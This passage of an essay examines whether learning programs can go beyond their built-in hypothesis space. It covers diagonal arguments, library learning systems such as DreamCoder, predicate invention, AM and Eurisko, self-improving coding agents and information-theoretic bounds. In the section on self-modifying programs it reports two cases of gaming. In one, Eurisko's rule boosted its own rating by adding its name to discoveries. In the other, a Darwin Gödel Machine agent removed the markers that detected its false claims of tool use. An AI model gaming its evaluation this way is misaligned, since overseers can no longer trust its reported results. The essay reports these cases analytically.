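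Kodner, Caplan and Yang, in *Another model not for the learning of language*, objected that Yang and Piantadosi had tested the learner on its training data and scored only the 25 most probable strings. They showed that a trigram model, which predicts each symbol from the two before it, could do well on several of the languages by this standard. In *Reply to Kodner et al* (2022), Piantadosi and Yang answered that a trigram model can represent those languages, but fails on others, such as the one with matching counts.

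The reply is right about trigrams. The complaint about training data is also fairly weak, because a learner that has seen ten strings and gets nearly all of the top 25 right must have produced some it had not seen. But a score based on 25 strings can't detect mistakes in longer strings. The programs are better evidence, because anyone can read the function for matching a's and b's and see that it works at every length.

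The learner also struggled with the language of all strings that contain equal numbers of a's, b's and c's in any order, which is easy to describe in English but awkward to express with these primitives. It could only approximate a fragment of English that, according to Kodner and colleagues, has 35 sentences. Both languages are expressible, but in practice they are beyond this learner's reach.

Runs took between a minute and seven days. *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023) reports that a neural network learned the same 56 languages from a similar amount of data in less time.

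Yang and Piantadosi's software also cuts programs off, usually after 1,024 steps or 64 nested calls. In the 2017 draft, a hypothesis that had not halted after a set number of calls got a prior of zero. Some cut-off is unavoidable because the learner has no general way to tell an endless program from a slow one, but it excludes some hypotheses that the language can express.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

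A faster computer would allow a later cut-off, but even unlimited time would not let a program learn every computable pattern. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed this in 1963, when he criticised Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a formal logic of induction. Putnam thought such a method should be computable and should eventually detect every computable pattern. He proved that no method can meet both requirements.

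Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof. A computable predictor is a program that always gives a probability for the next bit. For any such predictor, a second program can run it, output a bit that the predictor gave a probability of one half or less, feed that bit back to it, and repeat. The resulting sequence is therefore computable, but the predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half, so it never learns the sequence.

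Laplace's rule, the formula $(s+1)/(n+2)$ from the urn example, makes a simple victim. If $s$ now counts ones instead of red balls, and we output a 1 whenever there is a tie, we get this:

| Bit | Rule's probability of a 1 | Bit we output | Probability the rule gave that bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2nd | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 3rd | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 4th | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |
| 5th | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
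| 6th | 4/7 | 0 | 3/7 |

The sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 forever. Most people would spot the pattern within a few bits, but after a million bits the rule still gives probabilities of about one half.

We can easily fix this particular failure by applying Laplace's rule separately to the bits that follow a 0 and the bits that follow a 1. The new predictor soon learns that 0 follows 1 and 1 follows 0. But if we construct a sequence against it in the same way, we get 1, 1, 0 and then 1, 1, 0, 0 repeated forever, which it never learns. A predictor that used the previous two bits would learn that sequence and fail on another. Every computable sequence has a program that predicts it perfectly, since we can write the sequence's own program into the predictor, but no single computable predictor can learn them all.

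A program can still defeat a learner that uses a universal language. Suppose the learner searches over all programs, always gives an answer, and has unlimited time and memory. The program that defeats it runs a copy of the learner and outputs the bit to which the copy assigns less probability. This program is one of the learner's own hypotheses, but to find out what it predicts, the learner would have to run a copy of itself, which would have to run another copy, and so on. Since the learner always answers, it must stop at some point and answer without the prediction it needed.

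So a system may be able to express every computable hypothesis and still be unable to learn all of them. This obstacle differs from the ones that stopped the dax program and Yang and Piantadosi's software, because the language already contains the hypothesis the system fails to learn, and more time would not help. A defender of the old argument can fairly say that every computable learner has hypotheses it can never learn. But these vary from learner to learner, so they don't form a class of representations that no program can reach.

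Solomonoff's learner is guaranteed to learn every computable sequence, so it can't be a program. If it were, Putnam's procedure would produce a computable sequence that it never learned. Sterkenburg considers whether being able to approximate the learner is good enough. Anyone who uses the approximation has to stop it at some point and make a prediction. If a program decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program can make that decision, then no program can carry out the whole method. He concludes that there can be no universal prediction method, which seems right if a method has to be something one can carry out.

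### Learners that work through a list

In 1967 E. Mark Gold studied learners whose hypotheses are programs. After each new piece of data, the learner guesses the number of a program, and it succeeds if it eventually settles on a correct one. The obvious strategy, *learning by enumeration*, is to list the hypotheses, perhaps simplest first, and always choose the first one that fits the data. If the true hypothesis is on the list, the data will eventually rule out every false one ahead of it.

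A computable learner needs a program that can generate its list of sequences and compute any bit of any sequence on it. Belot shows that no such list contains every computable sequence. Given such a list, a program can produce a new sequence whose first bit differs from the first bit of the first sequence, whose second bit differs from the second bit of the second, and so on. The new sequence is computable but isn't on the list. Listing all programs instead doesn't solve the problem, because some never print a next bit and the learner would wait forever for it.

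Other computable learners can do better. Belot's example, from the 1970s, uses sequences that describe themselves. Each begins with a run of zeros followed by a 1, and the count of zeros is the number of a program that generates the whole sequence. A learner can predict zeros until the first 1 appears, then run the program with that number, making only one mistake. Yet no learner by enumeration can learn all these sequences. A program can use its own number, so for any list, some program generates a sequence that starts by encoding that number in zeros and then differs from each sequence on the list in turn.

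This relies on a trick with numbering, but a less artificial learner also beats enumeration. After $n$ bits, it runs roughly the first $\log_2 n$ programs side by side, looking for one that reproduces all the data and gives a next bit. Each wrong prediction permanently eliminates a program, so the learner makes at most about 20 wrong predictions in the first million bits. Its error rate falls to zero on every computable sequence. However, it may make no prediction for some early bits. If the right program is number 100, Belot's proof guarantees predictions only after $2^{100}$ bits. These missing predictions keep the learner from being wrong every time, because a program trying to contradict each prediction could wait forever for one that never comes. Even so, no computable learner makes only finitely many errors on every computable sequence.

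Belot also finds that computable Bayesian learners can match the predictions of any other computable learner, but only if confidence doesn't matter. Those that learn more than a list allows must keep returning to probabilities close to one half on some sequences, however much data they have. A Bayesian who learns all the self-describing sequences also can't assign probability 1 to the claim that the data is computable, even if she knows that it is.

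Gold's best-known theorem concerns learning a language from examples alone, and it doesn't depend on computability. Suppose the possible languages are "only a", "a or aa", "a, aa or aaa" and so on, plus the infinite language that contains every string of a's. A teacher repeats "a" until the learner guesses the first language, then adds "aa" until the learner guesses the second, and so on. If the learner never guesses one of these finite languages, it fails to learn that language. Otherwise, the teacher goes on to present the whole infinite language, and the learner fails to learn it because it keeps changing its guess forever.

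For decades people took this theorem as evidence that children must be born with substantial knowledge of grammar. Yang and Piantadosi object that it assumes a parent who would mislead a child indefinitely. Their learner gets strings drawn at random from the language, so it can treat the continued absence of longer strings as evidence that the language is finite. Gold's theorem is correct, but it has little bearing on learners in this more ordinary situation.

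### Sequences that no program computes

There are more infinite sequences of bits than programs, so most sequences have no program that prints them. One example is the *halting sequence*, whose $k$-th bit is 1 if program $k$ eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. Turing's proof shows that no program can print all of it correctly.

A program can still represent this sequence in some sense. The definition just given is a short piece of text, and proof-checking software can derive theorems from it. A learner could also test the hypothesis that its data is the halting sequence. If the fifth bit is 0 but program 5 later stops, the hypothesis is false. The learner can't, however, work out every bit in advance. Most uncomputable sequences don't even have a finite definition in any given language, so neither a person nor a program could use that language to specify one.

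Uncomputable data need not be a problem for a learner either. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the results will almost certainly form a sequence that no program prints, but the source is computable, and Solomonoff's learner correctly gives probabilities close to one half. The learner can fail when the probabilities themselves follow an uncomputable rule. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature is not, to his knowledge, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are". Whether any natural process follows such a rule is an open question, and it's hard to see how a finite amount of data could settle it.

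Nobody has shown that human thought can do what no program can, though the philosopher J. R. Lucas in 1961, and later the physicist Roger Penrose, argued that it can. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent program that proves theorems of ordinary arithmetic will fail to prove some true statement, and they claimed that mathematicians can see that this statement is true. Putnam had already raised the main objection in 1960. Mathematicians can see that the statement is true only if they know that the program is consistent, and a suitable program can itself prove that if it is consistent, the statement is true. Lucas and Penrose would need to show that people could see that a program complicated enough to match human reasoning is consistent, and neither did.

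Behavioural tests alone can't settle the matter, because a lookup table can reproduce any finite list of answers. Belot and Sterkenburg find it plausible that human methods of prediction are computable, which is a reasonable working assumption but not a proof.

Putnam's argument would apply even to an uncomputable mind. Someone who could always tell whether a program will stop could work out the halting sequence and many others that no ordinary program can print. But Sterkenburg points out that the same construction works for methods that use this ability. Someone else with the same ability could follow her method and always choose the bit to which she gave a probability of one half or less. She would never learn the resulting sequence, even though she would have the means to work it out.

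## How search can enlarge its own vocabulary

Yang and Piantadosi's learner never found exact programs for some formal languages it could express, because its primitives made the right programs long and awkward. A human programmer would write and name a few helper functions, then build the rest of the program from them. Learning programs can do the same. Whether this takes them outside their original hypothesis space depends on the kind of function they add.

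### What a new name changes

Suppose we add XOR, which means "one or the other, but not both", to the dax program's AND, OR and NOT. SMALL XOR RED is short for (SMALL OR RED) AND NOT (SMALL AND RED). We can always replace XOR with its definition, so the program can still express exactly sixteen concepts. Logicians call a language with such added words a *definitional extension* of the original. It can't express anything the original couldn't, however many words it adds.

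Naming a repeated piece of a solution can make the whole solution much easier to find. Suppose a program tries out strings of symbols until one solves its task. Its alphabet has 10 symbols and the solution is 12 symbols long, so there are $10^{12}$ strings of that length to try. At a million strings a second, that takes up to 12 days. Now suppose the solution is one four-symbol piece used three times. If the program adds a symbol that stands for that piece, its alphabet grows to 11 symbols and the solution shrinks to three. There are only $11^3 = 1{,}331$ strings of that length, and trying them all takes about a thousandth of a second.

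The program first has to find the piece. If the piece is the whole solution to an easier task, finding it takes at most 10,000 attempts. Otherwise, the program could name each of the 10,000 possible pieces in turn and try 1,331 strings with each, for a total of about 13 million strings, still 75,000 times fewer than a trillion.

A name that doesn't appear in the solution makes the search slower. If the 12 symbols contain no repeated piece, adding a name raises the number of strings from $10^{12}$ to $11^{12}$, about three times as many. A program that adds a name therefore relies on future tasks resembling past ones, and the name becomes part of its inductive bias.

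### Building a library

Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, describe a system that adds names over and over. Each of its tasks consists of a few examples, such as some unsorted lists and their sorted versions, and DreamCoder has to write a program that fits them. It works in a cycle of three steps, two of which get their names from sleep:

1. *Waking.* The system searches for programs that solve its tasks, starting with the ones it considers most probable. Short programs get a head start, and a neural network looks at the examples and predicts which functions will be useful.
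2. *Abstraction.* The system looks for pieces that its solutions share. It adds a piece to its library of functions if this reduces the total length of the library and the rewritten solutions.
3. *Dreaming.* The system assembles random programs from the library, runs them to create practice tasks, and trains the network to predict the solutions. Real tasks that it has already solved make up half of the training.

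The abstraction step has to find structure that programs share even when their text differs. Suppose the system has solved two tasks, doubling every number in a list and subtracting one from every number. In its basic language, both solutions are complicated recursive programs (programs that call themselves), with the arithmetic deep inside. DreamCoder considers about $10^{14}$ ways of rewriting such programs without changing what they do, using a compact data structure to avoid listing them all. In one pair of rewritings, the two programs differ only in the arithmetic. The part they share applies a function to every item in a list, which programmers call *map*.

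DreamCoder defines later names using earlier ones. In the experiments with lists, it first learned to filter a list, then used filtering to find the largest number, and then used that to find the $n$th largest. After six cycles it could sort a list by taking the largest number, the second largest and so on. This program calls five functions, and the system found it in less than 10 minutes. Written in the original primitives, it has 32 function calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for it would take more than $10^{72}$ years.

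Researchers also tested DreamCoder on 108 text-editing problems from a programming competition, such as turning "Grace Hopper" into "G.H.". Before learning, it solved 3.7 per cent of them within 10 minutes each, and afterwards it solved 79.6 per cent. Given as much computing time as the competition allowed, it solved 84.3 per cent, slightly more than the best entrant. In another experiment, it started with arithmetic and a few list operations and had to work out 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from numerical data. It learned 93 per cent of these laws and identities after building up its own vocabulary of vector operations. One function in its library was a general inverse-square law, which it used for both gravity and electric force.

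Ellis and colleagues removed either the library or the network to see which parts mattered. The full system did best in every domain. It solved nearly all the new picture-drawing and block-tower tasks, while no other version or rival method solved more than 60 per cent.

The DreamCoder paper also acknowledges that equivalent programs "could in principle be written in the starting language". The sorting program was therefore in DreamCoder's hypothesis space from the beginning. Finding it was far from practical at first, and the system made it practical without a programmer's help. However, this depended on the researchers' choice of tasks, because the abstraction step would have found nothing worth naming if the tasks had had nothing in common.

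DreamCoder's successors are much faster. Most of the computation in DreamCoder's abstraction step goes to rewriting programs. *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2022) presents Stitch, which builds candidate functions directly. Stitch starts from a function that is all blanks and fills them in one at a time, tracking where the unfinished function still matches the existing programs. Filling in a blank can only reduce the number of matches, so Stitch can calculate the most that any completed version could save. It drops the candidate if that maximum is less than what the best function found so far saves.

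Bowers and colleagues found that Stitch was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder's abstraction step, with libraries of similar quality. On collections of 250 longer programs for technical drawings and block buildings, DreamCoder found no functions in several hours. Stitch took at most 77 seconds on average and shortened programs it hadn't seen by a factor of 2.5 to 11.6. But Stitch can't discover *map* by itself, because the code that programs share appears only after they are rewritten. Bowers and colleagues had to add a rewriting step to recover such functions.

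Other systems have had mixed results. *REFACTOR-VLA* (2026) applies library learning to data from robots. It found three reusable abstractions in the language of the task descriptions but failed at the level of movements, where its vocabulary lacked the structure the method needs. *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (2026) has a language model write the abstractions. A person still writes the first prompt, which includes simple examples such as an "eat" operation that changes "not eaten" into "eaten". Without such examples, language models tend to produce abstractions that are too fine or too coarse.

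### Primitives learned from raw data

DreamCoder and Stitch start with primitives that people wrote. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called NLI that learns its primitives too. One neural network reads a few examples and writes a program as a string of numbered tokens. A second network runs the program one token at a time. The tokens have no meaning at first. Training adjusts both networks until the programs give the right outputs, with a small penalty for using many different tokens.

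In one experiment, a system was trained to shift a sequence one to five places to the left. By the end, token 231 shifted the sequence by one place and token 476 shifted it by two. When first given a shift of eight places, the system wrote a program with four copies of token 231 and two of token 476.

NLI's first guess is usually wrong on unfamiliar tasks, so it improves the guess with a search. It temporarily allows blends of tokens, which it can adjust in small steps to reduce the error on the examples, and then gradually forces each blend back towards a single token. The search makes almost all the difference:

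| Training tasks | New tasks | Network that answers straight from the examples | NLI, first guess | NLI after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts of 1 to 5 places | Shifts of 6 to 10 | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| Shifts of 7 to 9 places | Shifts of 1 to 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Single operations | Operations in combination | 13% | 17% | 91% |

The middle row is the most surprising, because the system had never been shown a shift of fewer than seven places. *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (Baek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability to find hidden parts more directly. Its system, NEO, is given only pairs of observations, from before and after an unknown series of operations. Some of the operations never occur alone in training. In an arithmetic version, each operation multiplies a number by 2, 3, 5 or 7. To explain how 73 became 273,750, NEO has to find a program with six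 multiplications, although it was trained only on programs of up to three.

A program counted as correct only if it also worked on a second pair. On these longer arithmetic problems, NEO's first answers were right about 2 per cent of the time, but this rose to about 70 per cent when it sampled 1,024 programs and chose the one with the most support. Baek and colleagues conclude that NEO had already learned the primitives and mainly had trouble combining them. They call the work a proof of concept because they used small vocabularies and artificial tasks.

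Nobody wrote "shift by one place" into NLI's code, so the programmers could not have foreseen that token 231 would mean this. But they fixed the number of tokens and the way programs run. Macfarlane and colleagues note that NLI's programs cannot branch and that its primitives cannot take a number as a setting. NLI therefore has no single token that can shift by any given number of places $k$, and has to build each shift from fixed ones.

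### Words that are not abbreviations

DreamCoder's new words all abbreviate something longer, but a new word can do more than abbreviate. Suppose a theory is meant to express that there are infinitely many things, and its only vocabulary is "is the same thing as" plus ordinary logic. It can include a sentence for "there are at least two things", another for "there are at least three", and so on forever. Any finite selection from this list is also true in a large enough finite world, so it doesn't express that there are infinitely many things, and neither does any other finite set of sentences in that vocabulary.

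Now add the relation "comes before", with three axioms:

- Nothing comes before itself.
- If one thing comes before a second, and the second comes before a third, the first comes before the third.
- Everything comes before something.

Every object has another that comes after it, and the first two axioms prevent the series from looping back. These three sentences can therefore replace the infinite list, and they imply nothing about sameness that the list doesn't. But we can't replace "comes before" with a definition in terms of sameness, because sameness alone can't put one object ahead of another.

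The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1952 that this works very generally, and William Craig and Robert Vaught strengthened his result in 1958. *On a question of Krajewski's* (2017) gives a proof. If a program can list a theory's theorems, and the theory is not true in any finite world, then some finite set of axioms using additional predicates (words for properties or relations) has exactly the same consequences in the original vocabulary. Hazen (2001) calls this a sort of converse to Craig's earlier theorem that removing words from a theory always leaves something one can axiomatise, though perhaps only with an infinite list.

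The post *finite axiomatisation* (2008), on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, explains the idea of the proof. Some of the new predicates describe enough arithmetic to represent sentences as numbers. Another picks out the true sentences of the theory, and another its axioms. The single sentence "all the axioms are true" can then replace the infinite list of axioms.

New predicates therefore let a learner whose hypotheses must be finite state some theories that it otherwise could not. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that these predicates will be helpful concepts. "Comes before" is a natural idea, but the predicates in the general proof only describe the theory's own sentences and a procedure for listing its axioms. The learner's code must also allow it to introduce predicates and write axioms about them.

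### Predicate invention

Inductive logic programming is a branch of AI in which programs learn logical rules from examples and background facts. Its researchers call the creation of new predicates *predicate invention*. *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a program that has to define "grandparent" using only "mother" and "father". The program could write four rules, for a mother's mother, a mother's father, a father's mother and a father's father. Or it could use two rules to invent a predicate that covers both mothers and fathers, and then define a grandparent as a parent's parent.

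The saving is small here, but it grows quickly with each generation. Defining ancestors ten generations back would take $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ rules without the invented predicate and three with it. Still, "parent" is only an abbreviation, like XOR. *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (2026) defines all predicate invention this way, as the discovery of concepts "expressed in terms of observable predicates".

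Invented predicates are less dispensable than that definition suggests. Suppose the target is people who have both a red-haired ancestor and a left-handed one, however far back, and the program has data on parentage, hair color and handedness. Any one rule covers only a fixed number of generations. A rule can also refer to the target itself, so that someone qualifies if a parent does. But this doesn't help if the red-haired ancestor is on the mother's side and the left-handed one is on the father's, because then neither parent may qualify. Without a new predicate, every finite set of ordinary rules either misses some of these people or includes others who don't qualify.

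Two invented predicates solve the problem. A person has a red-haired ancestor if a parent has red hair, or if a parent has a red-haired ancestor. A similar pair of rules defines having a left-handed ancestor, and a fifth rule requires both. Each new predicate is defined using only observable predicates and itself. Because it appears in its own definition, replacing it with that definition never eliminates it.

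Whether a new predicate adds expressive power depends on the language it is added to. In *The Appropriateness of Predicate Invention as Bias Shift Operation in ILP* (1995), Irene Stahl proved that in some restricted languages, inventing predicates can never make a failed learning task solvable, and she identified languages in which it can.

A new predicate may lead to a better theory even when the learner could do without it. *Using the Language of Thought* (Dechter, 2018) describes a learner that looks for a compact set of rules to explain facts about families. It could observe who was male or female and who was whose mother, father, son or daughter. Its first five theories used only these predicates. The sixth and best also used a new two-place relation, which turned out to be "parent". Dechter had allowed for unnamed predicates in the learner's rules but not specified what this one would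 mean.

Recent systems use language models to suggest new predicates. *ADVENT* (2026) estimates whether a program's existing predicates are sufficient for the task. If not, a language model proposes new ones, and a program in the logic language Prolog tests them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that language models make predicate invention much more promising, because older methods often produced predicates that nobody could interpret. But it describes the claim that language models have solved the problem as a research programme, not a completed result. It adds that a logical check can show that a new predicate is consistent with certain premises, but not that it corresponds to anything in nature.

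### Programs that change their own rules

Paul Utgoff built one of the first learners that noticed when its language was too small. In *Shift of Bias for Inductive Concept Learning* (1986), he describes a program called STABB, which worked with another program, LEX, that was learning to solve integrals. LEX had found a method for integrating $\cos^7 x$ and needed to work out when the method applies. The method splits off one cosine and rewrites the rest:

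$$\cos^7 x = (\cos^2 x)^3 \cos x = (1 - \sin^2 x)^3 \cos x$$

This works only if splitting off one cosine leaves an even number of them, so the exponent must be odd. LEX had a term for integers but none for odd integers. STABB worked backwards through the solution, deduced the condition, and added a term for odd integers to LEX's language. LEX could then express a rule that had been outside its hypothesis space. The procedure for making new terms never changed, and it could add only terms that its own language could define.

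Douglas Lenat's 1976 program AM began with 115 concepts, mostly from set theory, and about 250 rules of thumb for creating concepts and judging how interesting they were. The starting concepts did not include numbers. By modifying its concepts, AM arrived at numbers, multiplication and primes. It also conjectured that every number has a unique factorisation into primes, but it then stopped producing interesting ideas.

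Lenat and John Seely Brown explained both the success and the failure in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984). AM stored its concepts as short programs in the language Lisp and changed small parts of them. For example, a program for testing whether two lists are equal can check that both are empty, or that their first items are equal and the remaining lists are equal. Removing the test on first items leaves a program that checks only whether the lists have the same length. Under this test (a, b, c) matches (x, y, z), which is close to the concept of the number three.

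A small change to a short Lisp program often produces a meaningful piece of mathematics, because Lisp's basic operations suit mathematics well. Lenat and Brown concluded that AM had depended on this match without their realising it. As AM's concepts moved further from the starting point, their definitions grew longer, and most changes to a long program produce nonsense. In *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984), Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna also criticised discrepancies between Lenat's description of the program and the program itself, which make it harder to know how much of the work AM did alone.

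Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could also change its rules of thumb. In AM these had been large blocks of Lisp, which random changes usually ruined, so Lenat divided each rule into many small labelled parts that Eurisko could alter separately. In 1981 he won a tournament of the space battle game *Traveller* with a fleet he had used Eurisko to design. He gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit and Eurisko 40 per cent. Eurisko also produced a rule that soon gained one of the highest ratings in the system by looking for valuable discoveries and adding its own name to the list of discoverers.

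Lenat and Brown's diagnosis partly supports the old argument, because Lenat chose the representations that made useful changes likely. But choosing a notation that makes numbers easy for a program to find is different from building numbers into the program.

Coding agents have revived the idea. A coding agent is a language model together with software that lets it read files, edit them and run commands. That software is code, so the agent can edit it too. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) reported in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* that an agent that edited its own software went from solving 17 per cent of a sample of software repair tasks to 53 per cent.

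The *Darwin Gödel Machine*, by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), is named after a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a program may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the change will help. Such proofs are rarely available in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead. It keeps an archive of agents and in each round picks some of them, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. It has each edit its own code in response to tasks it failed. New versions that still work join the archive.

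After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software repairs, up from 20 per cent for the original. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The language model did not change, but the agents had given themselves better tools, such as one for viewing part of a file and another for replacing a single passage instead of rewriting the whole file. They also learned to make several attempts and choose among them.

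The original agent could already run any command on its computer, so it could have made all the same edits. As with DreamCoder, the new vocabulary made the agent more capable in practice without expanding what it could express. One agent also gamed its evaluation, much as Eurisko's self-promoting rule had. The researchers had added markers to detect when an agent falsely claimed to have used a tool, and this agent improved its score on that test by removing them.

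In *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025), Wang, Piękos and colleagues argue that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be, so they choose agents by how well their descendants have done so far. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, their best agent solved 56.7 per cent and the Darwin Gödel Machine's solved 53.3 per cent, both starting from 40 per cent. That is a difference of two tasks, so the more convincing result is that their method used less than half the computing time. In *Hyperagents* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also let the system edit the procedure that proposes its changes, which was fixed in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

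### Exploring a space and transforming it

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes two kinds of creativity that are relevant to these programs. Both involve a *conceptual space*, which is a style of thinking, such as tonal music or a branch of chemistry, together with the rules that determine what is possible in it. Someone can explore the space by finding new things that the rules allow, or transform it by changing a rule so that previously impossible things become possible. One of her examples of transformation is August Kekulé's discovery of the structure of benzene. Chemists had thought of carbon molecules as open chains. No open chain could account for benzene's properties, and Kekulé proposed a ring instead.

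By this standard, a dax program with AND and OR explores when it finds SMALL OR RED. Adding NOT transforms the space, because the program can then express sixteen concepts instead of four. Adding XOR after that doesn't transform the space, because XOR only abbreviates a concept the program can already express.

Geraint Wiggins, a researcher in computational creativity, made Boden's distinction more formal in *A Preliminary Framework for Description, Analysis and Comparison of Creative Systems* (2006). He starts with a universe of all possible concepts and three sets of rules, which determine which concepts belong to the conceptual space, how the system moves from one concept to the next, and how it judges the results. Transforming a space means changing the rules that define it or the rules for moving around in it. These rules are expressions in some language, so the possible rule sets also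 form a space. A system that looks for better rules is exploring that space, with its own rules for moving through it and judging what it finds.

For example, suppose a second program decides which of AND, OR and NOT the dax program may use. When the second program switches from AND and OR to all three, it transforms the dax program's space, but it is only exploring its own space of eight possible selections. The nested model that chose between AND and OR in the red-or-round game worked the same way. *Synthesizing DSLs for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) formalizes this kind of search as the problem of finding a language that contains a solution to each of several tasks.

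Defenders of the old argument can use Wiggins's analysis to support it. Whenever a program seems to leave its space, we can define a larger space that includes the program and its rules for changing rules, and the code fixes that larger space in advance.

Ammon (2010), in *Informal Concepts in Machines*, thinks that a machine can break out of any such boundary. Suppose a program lists functions $f_1, f_2, \ldots$ that always give an answer. A simple procedure can write a program for the function

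$$g(n) = f_n(n) + 1$$

As in the proof about learning by enumeration, the new function differs from every function on the list. If $f_1$ always gives 1, $f_2$ always gives 2, and so on, then the new function is $g(n) = n + 1$, which no constant function matches. Putting $g$ at the front of the list and repeating the procedure gives another new function, with values 3, 2, 3, 4, 5 and so on.

The proof is correct, but it doesn't support Ammon's conclusion that such a machine goes beyond the limits of any given Turing machine, at least in the sense that matters here. The procedure needs a list to work on. If the starting list is fixed, a single program can produce that list and every function the machine will ever add to it, and applying the procedure once more gives a function the machine never produces. If new lists keep arriving from outside, the machine isn't working from its code alone.

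The regress supports premise 3, and self-modification can't refute it. But the premise is much less interesting when the top level is a universal language. If the top level offers only AND, OR and NOT, we can list all sixteen concepts the program could ever reach and check that "heavy" isn't one of them. AM wrote its concepts in Lisp, and the Darwin Gödel Machine writes its tools in Python. Both languages are universal, so the outermost space leaves out only what no program with the same input could compute. If human thought is a computation, Kekulé had the same kind of limit, and it would be strange to conclude that he only reweighted the chains.

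In practice, programs like these stop long before they reach the limits of what their language can express. Lisp could express all the mathematics AM never found. AM stalled because it had no good way of deciding which changes to try next, and a larger space would not have helped.

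## Whether computation can add information

The old argument also has a mathematical form, which uses proven theorems to conclude that a program's output cannot contain more information than its code and input. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, accept the theorems but argue that they leave out what a learner with limited time can gain.

### Information about an unknown fact

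Suppose somebody picks a whole number from 1 to 8 at random and tells a program only whether it is odd or even. Identifying the number takes three bits, and the program has one of them. If the number is odd, the program can guess 5 and be right one time in four instead of one time in eight. It can't do better than that on average, no matter how long it computes or how many random numbers it uses.

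The *data processing inequality* is the general form of this result. Let $W$ be an unknown fact, $X$ some data about it, and $Y$ anything computed from $X$ without further access to $W$. Then

$$I(Y;W) \le I(X;W)$$

The *mutual information* $I(X;W)$ is the average number of bits by which knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $W$. If the programmer knows that the person likes 7 and writes this into the code, the guesses will improve, but the code then contains evidence and counts as part of the data.

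*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) applies the inequality to a language model that generates its own training data. The new data depends only on the model and random noise, so training on it can't increase the model's information about the ability the training is meant to produce. Data or checks from outside this loop can increase that information.

### The shortest description

A second bound applies to individual strings. The *Kolmogorov complexity* $K(x)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $x$ and stops. A program of a few hundred characters can print the first million digits of π, even though they look patternless. A million digits chosen at random would almost certainly need a program of about 3.3 million bits, because short programs are too few to print more than a tiny share of the possible strings.

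If $f$ is a program that transforms $x$ into something else, then

$$K(f(x)) \le K(x) + K(f) + c$$

where $c$ is a constant. To see why, take the shortest program for $x$ and pass its output to $f$. The constant covers the instructions for joining the two. For example, a program can print the digits of π in reverse order with one extra line. If $f$ is a learning program and $x$ is its training data, then $f(x)$ is the trained network, and its shortest description can't be much longer than the code and data together.

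A short program can still print complex strings if it prints enough of them. A few lines of code can list every thousand-bit string, and most of these have a complexity close to a thousand bits. But to print one particular string and nothing else, the program usually needs that string's position in the list, which takes about a thousand bits.

### What a theory can prove about complexity

In 1974 the mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved a related limit. For any sound theory whose theorems a program can list, there is a number $L$ such that the theory never proves that a particular string has complexity greater than $L$, even though all but finitely many strings do.

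Suppose a 5,000-bit program contains a theory's axioms and lists its theorems until it finds one of the form "the complexity of string $x$ is more than 10,000", then prints $x$ and stops. If the program found such a theorem, it would print $x$, so the complexity of $x$ would be at most 5,000 and the theorem would be false. A sound theory therefore can't prove any such theorem. The proof is related to Berry's paradox about "the smallest positive integer not definable in under sixty letters", a phrase that seems to define that integer in fifty-seven letters.

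Theorems can be more complex than the axioms they follow from. A simple theory can prove "$x = x$" for every string $x$, however complex. Chaitin's theorem limits what we can prove about complexity, not how complex an output can be. Finzi and colleagues cite an estimate that $L$ is often no more than a few thousand. If so, theories of that size can't prove that a particular trained network contains even a megabyte of information in this sense, whether or not it does.

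### A strategy from a few lines of rules

AlphaZero (2018) began with only the rules of chess, shogi and Go, and learned by playing against itself. Its predecessor AlphaGo had begun with records of human games, so critics could say that its programmers had supplied its knowledge. AlphaZero's neural network takes a position, suggests moves and estimates who will win. A search uses the network to look several moves ahead and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. Training then adjusts the network so that its output more closely matches the search and the results of the games. The improved network improves the next round of searches, and the cycle repeats.

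The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, and the training algorithm is also a short program. Together they produce a network that has tens of millions of adjustable numbers and plays better than any human. No one could have written its strategy into the code, because no one knew it.

The bound on description length still holds. The rules, the training algorithm and its pseudorandom seed together describe the trained network, because repeating the training exactly would reproduce it. Perfect play also has a short description, the *minimax* procedure, which follows every continuation to the end of the game and chooses the move with the best guaranteed result. The program is a few lines long, but its running time grows exponentially with the size of the board, so no computer could finish running it for chess.

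The data processing inequality holds because, in Claude Shannon's theory of information, only uncertain things carry information. The best move in a game follows from the rules, so anyone who knows the rules is assumed to be certain of the move already, an assumption Turing objected to.

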